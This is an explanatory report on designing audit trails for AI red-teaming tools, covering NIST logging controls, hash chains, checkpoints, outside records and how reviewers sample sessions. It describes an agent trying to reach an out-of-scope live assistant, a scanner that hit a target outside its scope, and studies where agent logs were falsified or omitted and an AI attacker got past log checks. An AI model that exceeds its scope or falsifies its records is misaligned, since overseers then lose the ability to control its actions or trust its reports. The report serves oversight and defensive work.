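Garak writes a run report, a web page that summarises the scores, and a hit log. The run report gives each attempt a status: 0 if garak has not sent it to the target, 1 if the target has responded but garak has not evaluated the response, and 2 if garak has evaluated the response. If the assistant being tested crashed at 10:15, the statuses would help show which prompts it had already answered.

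The hit log contains only the attempts that garak scored as successful attacks. In one example from garak's *Reading the results*, a detector passed 17 of 20 outputs, a failure rate of 15%. Someone who kept only the hit log would have the three failed outputs but could not calculate that rate. They also could not show whether another strange prompt came from the scan, because it might have produced one of the 17 outputs that passed. Neither file, as documented, has a field for the operator or the permission.

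UK AISI's Inspect framework writes a log for each task, even if an error or the operator interrupts it. According to AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the task, model, settings, every sample with its input and output, and a status that shows whether the run succeeded. One command turns a log back into a configuration file for repeating the run. If the operator retries a failed run, Inspect creates a new log and keeps the old one, so a reviewer can see both.

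By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests to a model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that end in an error. That is enough for debugging, but for an audit trail the operator should turn on `--log-model-api`, which keeps them all, because a dispute may be about a successful call later in the run.

Inspect is better than many tools at recording corrections. If a reviewer changes a score with the proper function, Inspect keeps the old value and records the author and the reason. However, the author's name is whatever the reviewer typed, and a script can bypass the function by loading a log, editing it directly and writing it back. A commercial platform described in Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* also lets operators correct automated judgements, but makes the reason optional. If an operator reclassifies a jailbreak as a refusal, the software lowers its severity and recalculates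 the attack success rate. Such a change may well be right, since automated judges make mistakes, but without a reason nobody can tell whether it was a correction or an attempt to make the results look better.

### What NIST requires

Control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. By this general standard, the AI-testing tools do well on event type and outcome but badly on identity, because they were built to study models rather than the people testing them.

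Another control, AU-10, covers non-repudiation, which means that people cannot convincingly deny what they did. It requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed an action. Digital signatures are one way to provide it. PyRIT's operator label does not, because anyone could have typed Tom's name. Even a signature shows only that someone used Tom's key, so it is good evidence against him if the key is in a hardware device he carries, but not if it is in a shared folder.

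AU-3 does not mention warnings or permission to test, but an optional addition to it suggests recording which access rules the system applied, and a scope check is one such rule. NIST also warns that extra information can mislead reviewers, make entries harder to find and harm people's privacy. These requirements seem to be current, since the only existing control NIST revised in its minor release of August 2025 was unrelated.

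NIST's guidance on managing logs is less settled. The final version dates from 2006. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) drafted a replacement, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, but the agency is still working through public comments, according to NIST's *Log Management* (2021), a project page last updated in November 2025. The draft deliberately avoids technical detail. Under it, organisations would decide which events each source must log and which it must not, how to synchronise clocks, and what to do when logging fails.

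Clock accuracy is easy to neglect. If the testing machine's clock is two minutes slow, the trail shows a load test that started at 10:14 as starting at 10:12, and the administrator may look for another cause of an outage at 10:15. NIST calls for timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or with a stated offset from it, at a precision the organisation chooses.

NIST's options for handling a logging failure range from an alert to a full shutdown. A hospital's record system should probably keep running without a log, but a security test can nearly always wait, so testing software that cannot write to its audit trail should not send anything.

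### One complete entry

The entry below records one attempt in an automated jailbreak of the assistant's copy. The names and values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
entry:          run-317, attempt 23
event:          prompt sent, answer received
sent:           2027-03-02 10:14:07.412 UTC
answered:       2027-03-02 10:14:11.090 UTC
directed by:    p.shah, signed in with a security key
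carried out by: redtest-agent-4, under task 88
source:         192.0.2.44, user agent "redtest/3.2.1"
target:         assistant-copy, build of 26 February
permission:     scope-219, version 2, hash 51c0...e8
scope check:    passed at 10:14:07.398 UTC
software:       redtest 3.2.1
technique:      jailbreak-rewrite 1.4
settings:       seed 7, temperature 0.8, limit 60 attempts
other models:   local-writer-2 (attacker), local-judge-1 (judge)
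label shown:    hazard low, severity moderate, misuse high,
                disclosure low (ratings of 20 February)
warning shown:  W12, "answers may contain dangerous instructions",
                to p.shah at 10:02:31 UTC
response:       approved after 41 seconds by typing "assistant-copy"
override:       attempt limit raised from 20 to 60, this run only
reason:         client asked for a longer run (request 2304)
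outcome:        restriction broken, according to local-judge-1
prompt:         restricted store, item 5520, hash b7d2...09
output:         restricted store, item 5521, hash 9e41...c7
```

The entry's number places it in a sequence, so a reviewer notices if attempt 22 is missing. The event line gives the entry's type, because the same trail also needs entries for blocked runs, cancelled warnings and exported files. The two times mark the start and end of the period in which this prompt could have affected the target. An administrator can compare both times and the source line with the server's own log.

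The person and the agent have separate lines, for reasons discussed below. The entry also records how p.shah signed in, because a security key is much better evidence of identity than a name typed into a text box. The target line includes the build because the company may change the assistant on Wednesday. If a later test fails to reproduce the jailbreak, that may only be because the developers have fixed it.

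The permission line identifies the exact version of the signed scope. A reference such as "scope-219" is not enough, since someone could add a target to that document after the test. The line therefore includes a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash, so if the archived scope file still gives 51c0...e8, it is the version the software checked. The time of the check shows that it happened before this prompt, not only at the start of the run.

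The next four lines are for anyone who wants to repeat the test. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, and the temperature controls how much a model varies its answers. Even with the same seed and temperature, a hosted model may answer differently. The record names the attacking model and the judge because another attacking model might write weaker prompts, and another judge might not count this answer as a failure.

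The audit trail should record the label as the tester saw it, because ratings change. Metasploit's contributors added a crash warning to the EternalBlue module in June 2017. An investigator who looked up the module today might blame a tester for ignoring that warning in May 2017, before it existed. Recording the date of the ratings and the number of the warning prevents this mistake.

The response line shows that p.shah saw the warning and approved the run after 41 seconds. An approval after half a second would suggest that nobody read the warning. A long delay is much weaker evidence that someone did read it, since p.shah may have been doing something else. The override and reason lines are copied from the approved override.

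The outcome includes the judge's name because a language model's verdict is an opinion. If a person later disagrees, that should go in a new entry, with this one left unchanged. The last two lines give the location and hash of the prompt and the output, but not their text.

The software should record every field up to and including the override reason before it sends the prompt, and the remaining fields afterwards. If the machine fails in between, the trail still shows that the prompt may have gone out. Most of these fields stay the same throughout a run, so the software can store them once, provided each attempt's record refers to them.

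### Harmful material in the log

Garak's hit log shows why the texts should be stored elsewhere. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, a guide to importing garak's results into a program that tracks security flaws, lists the log's fields, which include the attacker's goal, the prompt and the model's output. Anyone who steals the file gets attacks that have already worked against that model, along with the model's outputs. Dreadnode's platform lets an operator export all of a project's findings to one file with a single button, and Dreadnode suggests using the successful prompts and responses as training data. That data can help make the model safer, but the same file would be just as useful to someone attacking it.

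Logs can also capture data inadvertently, including personal information, passwords, private keys and access tokens, according to Scarfone and Souppaya. In a test of the staff assistant, the memorisation technique could put a colleague's medical details into the log, and an agent's logged commands could include the password it used to sign in. The software can avoid some of this by not saving sensitive data in the first place. For instance, when an operator enters a model's access key in the browser interface of Microsoft's PyRIT, the tool keeps the key in temporary memory and does not write it to disk.

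There are four main ways to handle the texts themselves, and they differ in what a reviewer can do afterwards.

| Method | What a reviewer can do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in the trail | Read the attack, check the judge's verdict and repeat the test | Everyone who can read the trail can also read the attacks, secrets and personal data |
| Redaction, which removes the sensitive parts | Follow what happened and see what kind of material was involved | The reviewer cannot check the missing part, and automatic redaction misses some secrets |
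| Hash only | Confirm that a copy from somewhere else is identical to the output | The reviewer cannot read the output or judge whether it was harmful |
| Full text in a separate encrypted store, with a hash in the trail | Check times and permissions without seeing the text, and open the text with further approval | If the company loses the key, it loses the evidence |

The separate store is usually the best choice for AI testing. Most reviews concern permission, timing or damage, and the reviewer can complete them without reading any dangerous answers. When the text matters, a second person can open it and use the hash to confirm that it has not changed. Credentials are an exception. The software should remove them before storing anything, because a reviewer needs to know that a password leaked but rarely needs the password itself. The tester should then ask the password's owner to change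 it.

A hash matches only exact copies, so a thief can avoid a match by changing one comma in the dangerous instructions before posting them. A plain hash also hides short, predictable text badly. If an output is a ten-digit phone number, an ordinary computer can hash all ten billion possibilities in a few hours and find the one that matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to each text before hashing it and keeping that value in the encrypted store.

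In the example, someone with access to the store could then check the forum post against the test's outputs. If one matched, the export entries would show who had copied it. If none matched, somebody might still have rewritten one, and the company would have to compare the texts by eye.

### Retention, access and the operator's privacy

NIST leaves the retention period to each organisation, which should keep audit records until it no longer needs them for administrative, legal or audit purposes. A single period for the whole record would be a mistake, because the harmful outputs are the most dangerous part and lose most of their value once the company has fixed the flaw and tested the fix. The company can delete them early and keep the times, names and permissions, which are much less dangerous and may matter years later in a contract dispute. If it keeps the random values, it can still check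 a leaked passage against the hashes. For personal data, however, it should delete the random values too, so that nobody can recover the data by guessing. A court order or an open investigation should suspend all deletion.

Old records are useful only if people can still interpret them. In an earlier version of PyRIT, the standard labels were `username` and `op_name`, according to Microsoft's *Resending Prompts Using Memory Labels Example*, and the local database was DuckDB instead of SQLite. An investigator who searched old records for `operator` might find nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody had run a test. Each entry or file should therefore include its format version number, and developers should keep the documentation for every version.

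Scarfone and Souppaya also ask organisations to decide who may read logs directly, who may see them only through a restricted view, and how to log that access. In an AI test, the client's administrators need the times and addresses, but few of them need the outputs. The tester should be able to read the entries about their own work, at least so they can point out errors. The system should log all access to the restricted store, including access by the people who run it.

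The trail also records the tester's working day in detail, including when p.shah started, how long she took over each warning and how often the software blocked her. NIST warns that records of inputs and times of use can reveal personal information. It treats session recording, such as capturing every keystroke, as a separate measure for well-defined situations, and says organisations should plan it with legal advice. Testing software rarely needs session recording, because an investigator needs to see the prompt that p.shah sent to the target but not the three drafts she deleted.

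Employers also should not use the trail to rank staff. If a manager praised testers for spending a long time on each warning, they would soon learn to wait before clicking. The recorded times would then be useless for checking whether anyone reads the warnings.

Pseudonyms can limit what outsiders learn from an audit trail. INJECT, a platform for cybersecurity exercises, replaces each participant's name with an ID in every log it exports. Its *Exercise log format* explains that an instructor who needs the names must have access to the exercise and download a separate key. A testing firm could likewise replace testers' names in the logs it gives clients, keep the key itself, and agree in the contract when it will reveal a name. INJECT's protection is only partial because each person has the same ID in every exercise, so anyone with several logs can follow that person from one to the next.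 A testing firm could issue new IDs for each client, since one client has no need to trace a tester's work for another.

### Agents and the people who direct them

When an agent runs the test, a single "operator" field is not enough. Recording only the person's name attributes to her thousands of actions that she never saw, while recording only the agent's name leaves no accountable person connected to the test. NIST's rule on non-repudiation allows for a process acting on someone's behalf, which suggests recording both names and the link between them.

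The agent should have its own account and credentials. If it borrows p.shah's, the target's log cannot distinguish the two, and neither can anyone who reads it later. The person's record should contain her instructions, the scope she attached, and her answers to warnings and requests. The agent's record should contain its model and version, each tool call, and the number of the task that it was working on. If it hands part of the work to a second agent, that agent's entries need the same task number and the name of the agent that started it. A short extract might look like this:

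```
10:01:50  p.shah           starts task 88: "Find out whether
                           assistant-copy refuses weapons questions"
10:03:12  p.shah           approves warning W12 for task 88
10:14:07  redtest-agent-4  sends attempt 23 to assistant-copy (task 88)
10:16:30  redtest-agent-4  requests assistant-live (task 88): blocked,
                           target not in scope
```

The first line helps to explain the serious event recorded in the last. P.shah named only the copy, so the attempt to reach the live assistant did not come from her instruction. If she had written "try it on whatever you can find", she would be more responsible for the same blocked request. Investigators can establish that an instruction was missing, as in the AISI incident, only if the trail includes the full text of what the person told the agent.

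The extract also shows that p.shah started the task and approved the warning, so she cannot later blame the agent for running a jailbreak. Whoever configured the agent may share responsibility for the blocked request, so the trail should record who chose the agent's model, tools and permissions.

These records have to come from the software that carries out the agent's requests, because an agent's own summary may leave out a step or describe it wrongly. The summary "tested the assistant as instructed", for example, would fit both of the agent's lines in the extract. If an agent writes a script that makes 300 requests, the software should log each request as it goes out, because an investigator would learn very little from a single entry for the script.

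Responsibility is hardest to trace when one organisation's system calls another's. NIST notes that the first system often records who made a request, while later ones record only that it came from an authorised person. The firm that hosts the assistant's model might therefore see only that the request came from the company's account. This protects the tester's privacy, and it can be enough if both logs contain the same request number. The host can then quote that number when it reports a problem, and the company can use it to trace the problem to the agent, the task and p.shah.

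## Protecting and reviewing the audit trail

An audit trail can settle a dispute only if it is unaltered and someone reads it. Cryptography helps guard against alteration, but review requires people with time, access and some independence from the tester.

### Linking the entries

A hash reveals a change to a single file. To protect a whole log, the software hashes each entry together with the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the formula for this hash chain:

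C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>)

X<sub>i</sub> is the new entry, C<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses an agreed starting value instead.

Suppose the log of the staff assistant's test has three entries, and someone later edits the second to read "scope check on assistant-copy: passed" to hide the agent's attempt to reach the live system. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

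| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p.shah approves warning W12 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | scope check on assistant-live: blocked | 8c07 | d15e |
| 3 | task 88 ends | 61b9 | 20f4 |

A reviewer who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the culprit also replaces 8c07 with d15e, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored hash depends on 8c07. Removing entry 2 or reordering the entries also breaks the chain.

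But a culprit who holds the whole file can also replace 61b9 with 20f4, and then every hash matches. Cutting the log short is even easier, because deleting entry 3 leaves two entries that still match. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. A log with its end missing therefore looks like the log of a shorter test.

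At least one testing tool has this weakness. NeuroSploit, an open-source program that uses AI agents for penetration tests, keeps a hash-chained log. Its developer, dos Santos (2026), reports in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* that the log passed tests for altered, removed and reordered entries, but that its defence against a complete rebuild has been designed and not yet implemented. In the same tests, NeuroSploit scanned a main target outside the authorised scope and logged the start as "allow". A hash chain can't detect this kind of error because it only checks whether the log was changed afterwards.

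### Copies and checkpoints

The simplest way to protect the audit trail is to send each entry, as the software writes it, to a machine that the operator does not control. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, acknowledge that a constant, reliable connection to such a machine makes their more elaborate scheme unnecessary. Most testing software already has a network connection, so its developers should try this first.

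If the outside party should not see the entries, the software can send a checkpoint containing only the number of entries so far and the latest hash. The outside party adds the time, signs the checkpoint and keeps a copy. In the example, a checkpoint of "3 entries, 61b9" would expose both the rebuilt chain, which ends in 20f4, and the shortened one, which has two entries. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes. A testing firm and its client could do this by each sending the other one email at the end of the day.

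A checkpoint protects only the entries before it. The proof about agents' logs in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) explicitly does not cover later entries. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, an operator could still delete up to ten minutes of entries. The software should therefore send an extra checkpoint at the end of each run and before any high-hazard technique, after logging the technique but before sending the attack.

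Erasing old prompts and outputs does not break the chain if the entries contain only their hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also records each erasure as a new entry in the chain.

### Keys that the machine destroys

Some tests take place on isolated networks, such as a factory's, where the software cannot send anything out. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme suits these cases. It works as follows:

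1. Before the test, the testing machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A<sub>0</sub>.
2. The testing machine encrypts each entry and adds it to a hash chain.
3. It uses the current key, A<sub>j</sub>, to calculate an authentication code for the latest hash. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
4. It calculates the next key, A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>), and destroys the old one.
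5. At the end, it writes a closing record and destroys the last key.

Someone who has the current key can calculate the next one but not the previous one. If a tester decides after entry 50 to falsify the log, the machine holds only key 51, so the tester cannot write a new version of entry 20. The tester could delete everything from entry 20 onwards, but adding a closing record there would require key 20, which is no longer on the machine. The trusted machine still has A<sub>0</sub>, so it can recalculate every key and detect the tampering.

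The scheme also derives each entry's encryption key from the entry's authentication key and type. The trusted machine can therefore let a reviewer read, but not alter, only certain types of entries, such as overrides.

Schneier and Kelsey state that their scheme cannot prevent deletion and can detect it only once the log reaches the trusted machine. It also cannot protect entries written after someone takes over the testing machine. This second limit is severe for testing software, because the operator often controls the machine from the start and could alter the program to keep a copy of A<sub>0</sub>. The scheme can therefore detect tampering by a tester who decides to change the log after a scan, but not by one who prepared beforehand. Kelsey later acknowledged, in an email that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is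 honest when the logs are written".

### Trees and public logs

Checking a hash chain becomes slow as the log grows. With 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event is in the log takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB of data. Crosby and Wallach reduced the data to about 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a tree.

The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then pairs the results, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose a log has eight entries and a reviewer has the root and entry 4. To check the entry, the reviewer needs only three more hashes:

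- the hash of entry 3, which combines with entry 4's hash to give the hash for entries 3–4
- the hash for entries 1–2, which combines with that result to give the hash for entries 1–4
- the hash for entries 5–8, which combines with that result to give the root

If the calculated root matches the one the reviewer already has, entry 4 is in the log and nobody has changed it. These three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover, so 20 hashes are enough for a log of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) entries. At the common size of 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

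A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a limit on the proof's size that works out to 21 hashes for a million entries. Crosby and Wallach's tree can also prove that a list of flagged entries is complete. If the software flags every override, a client could ask for all of March's overrides and check that the testing firm had not left any out.

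Certificate Transparency uses such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. The logs cannot stop an authority from issuing a certificate to the wrong person, but they let the website's owner notice. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log could show different versions to different people, so its users still have to trust it to some extent. Independent witnesses who compare and sign its roots can reduce how much users need to trust it.

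Rekor, a public log of software signatures run by the Sigstore project, is a more practical model for testing firms. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log returns an inclusion proof a few seconds after each upload, and users should keep the proof with the signed file. Version 2 no longer supplies signed timestamps, so users get them from a separate service. Sigstore had not yet added witnesses when it released version 2, but NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes them as built in.

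A testing firm should keep its audit trail private, but it could publish the hash of each checkpoint. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for this kind of log, allows people to register a hash when the content itself is too sensitive. It also warns that records about the entries can reveal the order of events. A firm that uploads a checkpoint at the start of every test may reveal when it is testing, so a fixed daily upload is safer. For most tests, keeping a copy of each checkpoint on the client's server is enough. A public log is more useful when the tester and the client might both want to change the record, for example after an accident that harmed a third party.

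### False entries and missing entries

All these methods protect entries after the software writes them, but they cannot show that an entry was true when written or that the software recorded every action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' audit trails, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain reveals log entries that were false when written. They added a chain to the log of aider, a program that runs an AI coding agent, and made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, as it should have been, because aider calculated the hashes from the false text.

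Omissions also happen by accident. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, the log from SWE-agent, another coding tool, looked complete but left out tool calls that the model had made. For example, when the model requested several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

Even careful readers miss many altered logs. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and asked readers to judge the altered and original versions separately. The best AI reader identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three human readers identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

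Checking the agent's log against a second record worked much better. From outside the agent's software, the researchers recorded its traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They then compared this record with the agent's log. Anything only in the outside record was an omission from the log, and anything only in the log was an invention or an alteration. In 84 new runs, using rules they had fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs.

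The coding tasks lasted up to seven minutes, and the agents could reach the network only through the logging system. An AI attacker that knew the rules could get past the checks by inserting copies of genuine sentences, and all 35 such attempts succeeded until the researchers corrected the check. Still, the comparison gives far better evidence than a hash chain or a careful reader can.

### Records outside the tool

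A tester's employer or client can obtain a second record in several places. The entries below follow from what passes through each place.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software's log | Techniques, settings, warnings, permission and approvals | Anything an altered copy does not write | The operator, if it stays on their machine |
| Network gateway | The address and time of each connection, and the content if the gateway can decrypt it | Traffic that takes another route, and the reason for a test | Whoever runs the network |
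| Model provider's log | The prompts and answers that pass through its service | Other targets, and models on the operator's own machine | The provider |

Reviewers need more than one record of a test. A gateway's log can show that 300 requests reached a server, but only the tool's log can show which technique generated them and which warning the tester saw. A program can match the two logs by request number.

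Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that the claim "every action is logged" needs the support of an independent record that every relevant action must reach. A log kept at an office gateway fails this condition if the tester can bypass the gateway by connecting the laptop to a mobile phone. The software should therefore be able to reach the target only through the gateway, for instance because the target refuses connections from anywhere else.

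A model provider's copy is hard for an operator to falsify. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their 84 runs, and each matched their own record exactly. But the provider sees only what the software sends it. In another experiment, the software recorded a failed test as a pass in the log and sent the same false result to the model, so the error appeared in the model traffic too. The outside record of processes showed the failure in all 11 runs where this happened. In a test of the staff assistant, the company's mail gateway would provide a similar outside record, because it would record a message to a real customer even if the testing software logged nothing.

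### Sampling sessions for review

Crosby and Wallach point out that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will check it. Similarly, an audit trail does little to deter misuse if testers know that nobody reads it.

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey of staff at a large Taiwanese medical centre. How certain staff thought punishment was helped predict whether they intended to follow privacy rules, and the strength of that relationship depended on computer monitoring. The survey had 303 responses and measured intentions, not behaviour, so it only modestly supports the idea that review deters people.

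Nobody has time to read every session, but a random sample can still make persistent misuse risky. If reviewers choose each session with probability p, and misuse takes place in k sessions, the chance that they choose at least one of those sessions is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If reviewers check a random 5% of sessions and the misuse is spread over 10 sessions, the chance that they check at least one of those 10 is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If the misuse is spread over 45 sessions, the chance is about 90%. To reach 90% when it is spread over only 10, they would have to review about 21% of all sessions.

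The formula gives the chance of opening the right session, which equals the chance of detection only if the reviewer always recognises misuse. If reviewers recognise it half the time, the effective value of p falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of detection is about 22% for 10 sessions and 68% for 45. The results of Dai and colleagues suggest that half is a generous assumption for subtle changes to a log, though an unauthorised target should be easier to spot.

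The formula also assumes that reviewers choose each session independently, that the tester cannot predict the choice, and that the log records the misuse. If a manager instead picks one tester in 20 and reads all of that tester's work, the chance of catching any particular tester stays at 5%, however many sessions they misuse. Sampling is also a poor defence against a single serious act, which has only a 5% chance of being selected, so reviewers need specific triggers for such acts.

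### A hospital's email warnings

The best evidence on responding to misuse comes from hospital records. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, *JAMA Network Open*, 2022) covers a large academic medical centre from January to July 2018. The centre's monitoring system identified 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating.

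The medical centre selected 219 of the 444 employees to receive an email the same night. The email stated that the employee had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The centre disciplined no one until the trial ended.

| | Emailed the same night | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
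| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |

This is a very large difference. The system had also logged and flagged the employees who received no email, but 40% of them did it again. More than a quarter of their further accesses came within ten days, so a monthly review would have come too late to prevent many of them.

The study has some weaknesses. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also describes the selection as random, without explaining the discrepancy. One author worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial took place at one centre, and its results cover only accesses the monitoring system could detect. The trial also does not separate the effect of learning that someone was watching from the effect of being reminded of the rule.

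The result probably applies best to an authorised tester who knowingly exceeds permission. Like the hospital employees, this tester has a named account, an employer who holds the log, and something to lose. A tester who scans one server outside the scope and receives a message about it that evening may well stop.

The hospital finding applies less well to misuse that is hard to define. The hospital could compare each access with a list of the staff treating that patient, but a reviewer of security tests may have to interpret a vague scope. Of the 326 further accesses, 313 involved the same patient as the first one, so the emails may mainly have stopped people from returning to one record. Similar emails may do less to deter a tester who exceeds the scope on a different system each time.

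The study offers almost no guidance on the other operators. An outsider running a local copy has no employer to email them a warning. An AI agent may not retain the warning in its next session, so it should go to the person who directs the agent and can change its permissions.

### Who should review, and when

The reviewer should be someone who neither ran the test nor administers the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two NIST controls, one on separating duties and one on protecting audit information from unauthorised changes. The person who signed the scope can explain it, but should not be the only judge of whether it was too broad. A testing firm with two employees could ask the client's security officer to do the reviews.

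Reviewers also need to understand the testing techniques, because someone who has never used sqlmap may be alarmed by a harmless query and miss a change to risk level 3. The triggers and deadlines below are suggestions.

| Trigger | What to check first | When |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider or the client reports damage | Whether the traffic came from the test | Immediately |
| An entry is missing, or two records disagree | Whether logging failed, with testing stopped meanwhile | Immediately |
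| The software blocks a target outside the scope | Whether someone mistyped an address or an agent chose it | The same day |
| Someone exports harmful output | Who needed it and where it went | The same day |
| A tester uses an override | Whether the client's request exists and covers it | The next working day |
| Random selection | Whether the targets, permission and outside record agree | Every week |

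Software can apply most of these triggers automatically. AI models can also help to sort the entries, but they are unreliable judges of evidence. In the *Hearsay* experiment, AI readers overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words, and 4% to 15% of the passages they cited were not in the material. An AI reviewer should therefore have to quote the entries it relies on, and an ordinary program should check that each quotation appears in the audit trail.

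### From an alert to an accusation

Most alerts will be false if misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 logs contain an alteration, and the reviewer performs as well as the best AI reader did. The reviewer would flag about five of the altered logs and about 50 of the 990 unaltered ones, so only about one alert in eleven would be correct.

The reviewer should therefore check an alert against a second record and ask the tester about it. The hospital's phrase "without a known work-related purpose" is a good model because it leaves room for an explanation. The message could name the target and time and ask which permission covered the test. The reviewer should send it the same day, even if a full review takes longer. If the alert suggests deliberate concealment, the reviewer should secure a copy of the records before sending the message.

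The reviewer also needs a way to record doubt. Zhao proposes three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Suppose a firm's policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment before the firm's agent sends it outside the firm. The mail gateway shows that one such email went out, but the complete approval log for that hour contains no approval for it. This contradicts the claim that the agent followed the policy. For another email, the firm lost the approval log for the relevant hour while moving its data, so the reviewer records the verdict as "undecidable" and names the missing record.

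This distinction matters because a reviewer who checks only whether an approval is on record cannot tell if a missing one was lost or never given. Even the first verdict does not establish intent. In Zhao's example, someone had clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window and may have thought that was enough. Before anyone takes disciplinary action, the tester should see the evidence and be able to add records, and a second reviewer should reach a verdict without seeing the first reviewer's.

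### Logging the reviewers

Reviewers can misuse their access too. Schneier and Kelsey expected anyone who checked a log to have an authenticated log of their own and to face regular audits. For testing software, the reviewer's log should record each search, each verdict with its reasons, and each access to the restricted store. The reviewer should not be able to edit it.

The review record should also include reviews that found nothing. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads 50 sessions and finds no problem looks the same as one who never opens the log. A second person can repeat a few closed reviews each month, including some with no findings. Drills can also add cases with known answers.

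Two organisations can avoid an endless chain of reviewers by checking each other. The testing firm reviews its testers, and the client checks a sample of the firm's verdicts against the client's own gateway records. The client's staff can open the firm's restricted results only through a system that logs their access, and the firm reads that log.

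## Testing whether the safeguards work

Anyone deciding whether to accept a tool can test its safeguards with cases whose right answers they already know. They will probably have to do this themselves, because few published evaluations exist. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing AI systems, cites several studies that found shortcomings in existing AI-testing tools. It concludes from them that tests need to be more realistic and that people need to judge results alongside language models. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people who red-team generative AI. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

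There seem to be no published trials of the labels or warnings in tools such as PyRIT and garak. The closest work, from 2026, tests whether AI agents stay within a given scope and whether their logs are reliable. Some of the tests below use ideas from it.

| Safeguard | Test | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk labels | Operators predict a technique's effect from its label alone, and the buyer then runs it in a test environment | Share of correct predictions | Operators do no better than someone who always gives the commonest answer |
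| Warnings | A few prompts show harmless imitations of dangerous requests | Share of imitations refused, and share of ordinary requests refused | Operators refuse both about equally often |
| Enforced limits | The buyer directs the tool at targets outside the scope | Share of cases in which any traffic reaches the target | A single connection |
| Audit trail | A reviewer describes a session from its log alone, then judges logs with and without a deleted entry | Share of facts correct, deletions noticed and intact logs wrongly flagged | The reviewer cannot name the operator or the permission, or misses the deletion |

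The buyer should write down the tool's version, its settings and the pass marks before testing, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. When a company claims that an evaluation supports its agent, Zhao asks for much the same, plus a comparison against a trivial baseline.

### Predicting an effect from a label

The buyer picks about 20 techniques with different effects and shows each operator only their labels. The names are hidden because an operator who recognises EternalBlue already knows what it does. For each label, the operator chooses one outcome: no lasting effect, a temporary outage, lasting damage, or data sent to an outside party. The buyer then runs each technique against a disposable copy of the target.

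If half the techniques have no lasting effect, an operator who always predicts "no lasting effect" will be right 50% of the time without reading the labels, so the labels are useful only if operators who read them score higher than that. Wrong predictions should also be sorted by cause. The wording is at fault if the operator misread an accurate label, and the rating is wrong if the operator read the label correctly but the technique had a different effect.

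Rare effects take many runs to find. If a technique crashes a server one time in ten, five runs will produce no crash 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the buyer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Misuse potential does not show up in a test environment, so the buyer has to rely on agreement between independent raters for that rating.

### Planting imitations of dangerous requests

The safest test design comes from Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, which changed only the text of a prompt, so approving it did nothing dangerous. The buyer also has to count how often operators refuse ordinary requests, because an operator who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the imitations of dangerous ones.

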